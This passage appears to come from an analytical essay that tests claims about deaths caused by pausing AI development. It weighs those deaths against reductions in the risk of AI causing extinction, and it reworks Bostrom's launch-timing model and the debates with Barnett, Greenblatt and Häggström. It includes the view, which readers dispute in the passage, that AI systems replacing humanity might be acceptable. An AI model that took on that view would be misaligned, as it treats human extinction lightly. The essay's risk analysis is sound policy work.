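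Readers can use the same steps to check someone else's estimate. Leaving out one of the multipliers has the same effect as setting it to 1.

1. Find out which year's deaths the author used. They should be the deaths projected for when the treatments would arrive.
2. See whether the author counts every death as preventable.
3. See whether the author allows for people who wouldn't get the treatments.
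4. See whether the author allows for AI failing to produce the treatments, or for biologists producing them without it.
5. Compare the treatment delay with the length of the pause. If the author treats them as equal, look for a reason.
6. Make sure a temporary delay doesn't appear as a permanent loss.
7. Ask how many years each person saved would gain.

Domingos claims that 5 million lives are lost for each month of delay. His figure is roughly right as a count of monthly deaths, though a little low. About 5.2 million people died each month in 2024, and about 6.3 million a month will die in 2035.

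He does much worse on the next three checks. He sets the preventable share and the probability to 1 by saying that AI will make people immortal, and he assumes that everyone will get the treatment. Clarke, who defends the claim in Merion West, acknowledges that not all of the deaths come from age-related illness but doesn't reduce the number.

Whether Domingos passes the fifth check depends on what he means by delay. He writes of delaying AI's progress, which could mean the delay to AI itself rather than the length of a pause. If so, and if each month's delay to AI delays treatments by a month, the other middle-case inputs give 1.75 million deaths a month. If he means a month's pause, they give about 0.9 million. His figure is several times too high under either reading of the middle case, but it is close to the high case of 4.8 million a month.

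His figure passes the last two checks. He counts one month of deaths for each month of delay, so he doesn't treat the loss as permanent. And if AI did make people immortal, counting deaths would be fair.

Domingos's own views about timing create another problem. Calum Chace's *Pedro Domingos* reports his view that AGI could be ten to a thousand years away. Many people alive today could benefit from AGI if it arrives in ten years. But if it takes a thousand, nobody alive today would live to see it, and biologists would probably have learned to treat aging long before, so a month's delay would lead to few deaths or none.

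Domingos also strongly opposed a six-month moratorium on AI development proposed by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks. At 5 million lives a month, the moratorium would have led to 30 million deaths, compared with about 5 million in the middle case.

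## Setting deaths from delay against the risk of catastrophe

A delay that leads to millions of deaths can still save lives on balance if it makes AI less likely to kill everyone. In 2024 about 62.4 million of the world's 8.2 billion people died, or 0.76%. If only people alive now count, and new treatments would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay saves lives on balance if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Reducing the risk from 10% to 9%, for example, saves 82 million lives on average, more than the 62 million lost to the delay.

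A lower estimate of the deaths lowers the break-even point in proportion.

| Estimate for a one-year pause | Deaths due to the pause | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Every death in 2024 | 62.4 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| High case | 58 million | 0.71 |
| Middle case | 10.5 million | 0.13 |
| Low case | 0.2 million | less than 0.003 |

These figures are slightly too high, because people who die during a delay would have gained from an earlier launch only if they had survived it. At a 50% risk of extinction, the 0.76 falls to 0.38. The figures also weight every death equally, which is reasonable only if the treatments cure aging. If treatment would add just ten years to each life, a one-year delay loses about 620 million years of life, while extinction would take roughly 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people. The break-even point is then below 0.2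 percentage points.

### Two views of the break-even rate

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, made this kind of comparison in an online discussion to argue against a pause. He supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would reduce it to 1%. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people would die during the pause, or 8.3% of the world's population. Even if a two-year pause halved the risk, the share of people who would die during it, about 1.7%, would exceed the one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

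His conclusion depends on the risk being 2%. If it were 20% and the same pause halved it, the pause would reduce the risk by ten percentage points and save more people than it lost. He also counts every death as preventable and assumes that each year of pause delays treatment by a year. With the middle case's inputs, the ten-year pause leads to about 95 million deaths, or 1.2% of the population, which is close to breaking even with his one-point reduction in risk.

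The person Barnett was answering accepted the arithmetic but expected a pause to reduce the risk by more than one percentage point a year, and thought slowing down was well worth it for someone in their mid-twenties. Barnett replied that a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, and that he estimated his own chance of being killed by AI in the next 20 years to be similar. He also asked whether the person had no old relatives they cared about.

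Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would accept a year's delay for a much smaller reduction in the risk of catastrophe, about 0.1 percentage points. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, he would accept it for 0.002 points, because he cares mostly about the long-run future. He requires the larger reduction because waiting has other dangers. A war or pandemic could interrupt a careful slowdown and leave worse people in charge of AI development, and he puts the chance of such a shock at around 1% a year.

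Greenblatt also guessed that most people's values imply a figure closer to 0.1 than to 1, because they care more about their children and about humanity having a future than about defeating aging. His opponent in that discussion pointed out that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt replied that they also spend very little on aging research, but partly changed his mind when his opponent noted how much ordinary medical research goes to diseases of old age. Spending is weak evidence here, since people spend little on problems they don't think they can solve.

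The choice between 0.76 and 0.1 often doesn't matter. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk. If the risk is 20%, a five-year pause would then reduce it by two percentage points a year, enough to justify the pause at either rate. If the risk is 2%, the reduction would be 0.2 points a year, enough to justify the pause at 0.1 but not at 0.76. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how much safer a pause would make it.

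### Bostrom's formula for when to launch

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years on average. With it, they have 1,400 if it doesn't kill them. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the comparison is between 60 years and 40, and the limit falls to 33%. If life would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 67%.

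The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never launching advanced AI. Someone who could wait a year and launch at half the risk should usually wait. Bostrom told a reader that he didn't intend the figure to show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

His next model allows waiting. People die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks continuously at rate r as safety research advances. The delay that gives people alive today the most expected years is

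best delay = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so r = −ln(0.9) = 0.105. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or 0.0007. The expression inside the logarithm is 1.074, so the best delay is 0.67 years, or about eight months. By then the risk has fallen only to 18.6%. Another year of waiting would lower it by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would miss a successful launch by dying first.

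Other assumptions change the eight-month delay considerably. In Bostrom's tables, a 3% discount rate raises it to 2.6 years, but the delay disappears if life after the launch is also twice as good. The model favours an early launch if safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. With no progress at all, it favours launching immediately even at a 95% risk of catastrophe.

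### The death rate in the formula

The constant mortality rate of 2.5% a year matches people's average remaining life but overstates how many die during a delay. It implies that 22% of people alive today will die within ten years, when the real figure is about 8%. Using the actual rate of 0.76% in the same formula raises the best delay in the example from eight months to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6%.

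A constant 0.76% isn't right either, because at that rate people would live another 130 years on average. The world's death rate stays low partly because births keep adding young people to the population. A person-affecting estimate counts only people alive today, who are all getting older. On the projections given earlier, their yearly mortality will rise from 0.76% to about 0.9% in ten years and 1.2% in twenty.

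We can allow for this because the best launch date depends on mortality at launch, not on how many years people have left on average. If m is mortality at launch, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m − m₁) / (m + r), which happens after about nine and a half years in the example.

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay at 2.5% mortality | At 0.76% | With mortality rising from 0.76% |
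|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 9 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 17 years |

With realistic mortality rates, someone chosen at random today has an 81% chance of living to see a successful launch if it comes in eight months and an 86% chance if it comes in nine and a half years, a difference of almost 400 million people. The best delay would be even longer if the treatments didn't save everyone.

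No comment in the long online discussion of Bostrom's paper seems to raise this problem, and Bostrom doesn't address it there. The closest comment is a reader's complaint that the paper takes the viewpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. In fact, 2.5% is roughly the yearly mortality of a 73-year-old in a rich country.

The same rule gives each person a best launch date. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and mortality doubles every eight years of age, an 80-year-old should want the launch now and a 70-year-old in about a year and a half. A 50-year-old should want to wait about ten years, and a 30-year-old about 20. Bostrom also concludes that old and sick people have reason to want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. He adds that a policy giving priority to the worst off should therefore favour speed.

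### Pausing early or late

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after AGI exists but before its developers release it widely. Once AGI exists, safety researchers can study it directly and use it to help with their research, so he expects risk to fall quickly at first. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, then more and more slowly.

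In one scenario AGI is five years away, and risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause once AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. If people could also reach AGI sooner, the model's best plan is often to hurry. With an initial risk of 20%, the best plan is to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

These results also assume the 2.5% death rate, discounting, and a better quality of life after AGI. Without discounting or the improvement in quality of life, the best pause for a 20% initial risk is 1.3 years at either the 2.5% death rate or the real one, because after that the risk falls by only about 0.4 percentage points a year. For a 50% initial risk, using the real death rate lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. The advice to pause after reaching AGI therefore still holds under these changes, but the advice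 to keep the pause short holds only if the initial risk is moderate.

Bostrom also considers safety tests, which make a fixed launch date unnecessary. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) favours pausing early instead. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start of AI's rapid takeoff cuts the accumulated hazard by 0.117, which raises the chance of survival by about 12%. After about 16 months, a pause does more harm than good, because people are by then living with a model that is already dangerous and there is little risk left that new knowledge could prevent. If developers move their research computing power into safety work, the first month is worth more than twice as much. If they use all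 of it to serve customers, they learn at half the usual speed, and pausing stops being worthwhile about a month sooner.

About 0.06% of people die in an ordinary month, so if a month's pause improves survival by anything like 12%, deaths from delay barely affect the decision. The 12% was calculated from one scenario rather than measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also accepts that a later pause could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects. The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from AGI itself that they couldn't learn from earlier models.

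### Killing most people to extend a few lives

One reader of the paper objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. If so, the simple model implies it would be better to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but the reader argued that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

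Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores how benefits and losses are distributed. He also saw a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers were the same. Killing some people to benefit the rest also leads to very unequal lives, which many people object to even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

The reader answered that the problem remains in the more detailed models, with smaller percentages. If a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the model comes while the risk is still 32%. The 32% is partly due to the high death rate the model assumes. With realistic mortality, the best delay is about 20 years, by which time the risk is below 18%. But an 18% chance of killing everyone is still enormous, and the reply about killing and allowing death is weaker when the people launching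 the system know the risk.

### Consent, children and humanity's future

Many people accept serious risks for themselves, as patients do before surgery, but they normally get to choose. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He is guessing, and people might answer differently if they were reminded that they will die anyway.

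Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in the online discussion. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open how eight billion people should decide.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He expects Bostrom to answer critics by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom said in the discussion that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view. But his paper ends with the practical advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth", so readers can reasonably take the paper as a recommendation.

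People alive today also care about what happens after they die, but Bostrom considers only their concern for others who already exist. Grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents, so he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this leaves out people's concern for humanity itself. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out happy lives, he argued, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom countered that governments spend much less on future generations than on current citizens, and often leave them large debts. Both can be right, since people can care less about the future than about themselves and still be horrified by extinction.

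Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results a lot. One reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of those generations. In the example with a 20% risk, their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the launch would move from eight months away to 11 years away. TheLAUNCH can be delayed this long because life expectancy changes slowly around the date that maximizes it.

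To include this concern in the break-even rate, suppose losing all future generations is k times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive now. A year's delay then breaks even at 0.76 / (1 + k) percentage points. Counting the two losses equally gives 0.38. Greenblatt's 0.1 corresponds to a k of about 6.6.

Barnett doubts that extinction caused by AI would mean losing the future in this sense. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization, but AI systems that replaced humanity could carry it on, and he thinks their lives might matter as much as ours. One reader called this a very strong claim without evidence, and Barnett answered that nobody has good evidence for the opposite assumption either. If he is right, k could be close to zero. The break-even rate would then rise back to 0.76 points, but no higher, because extinction would still kill everyone alive.
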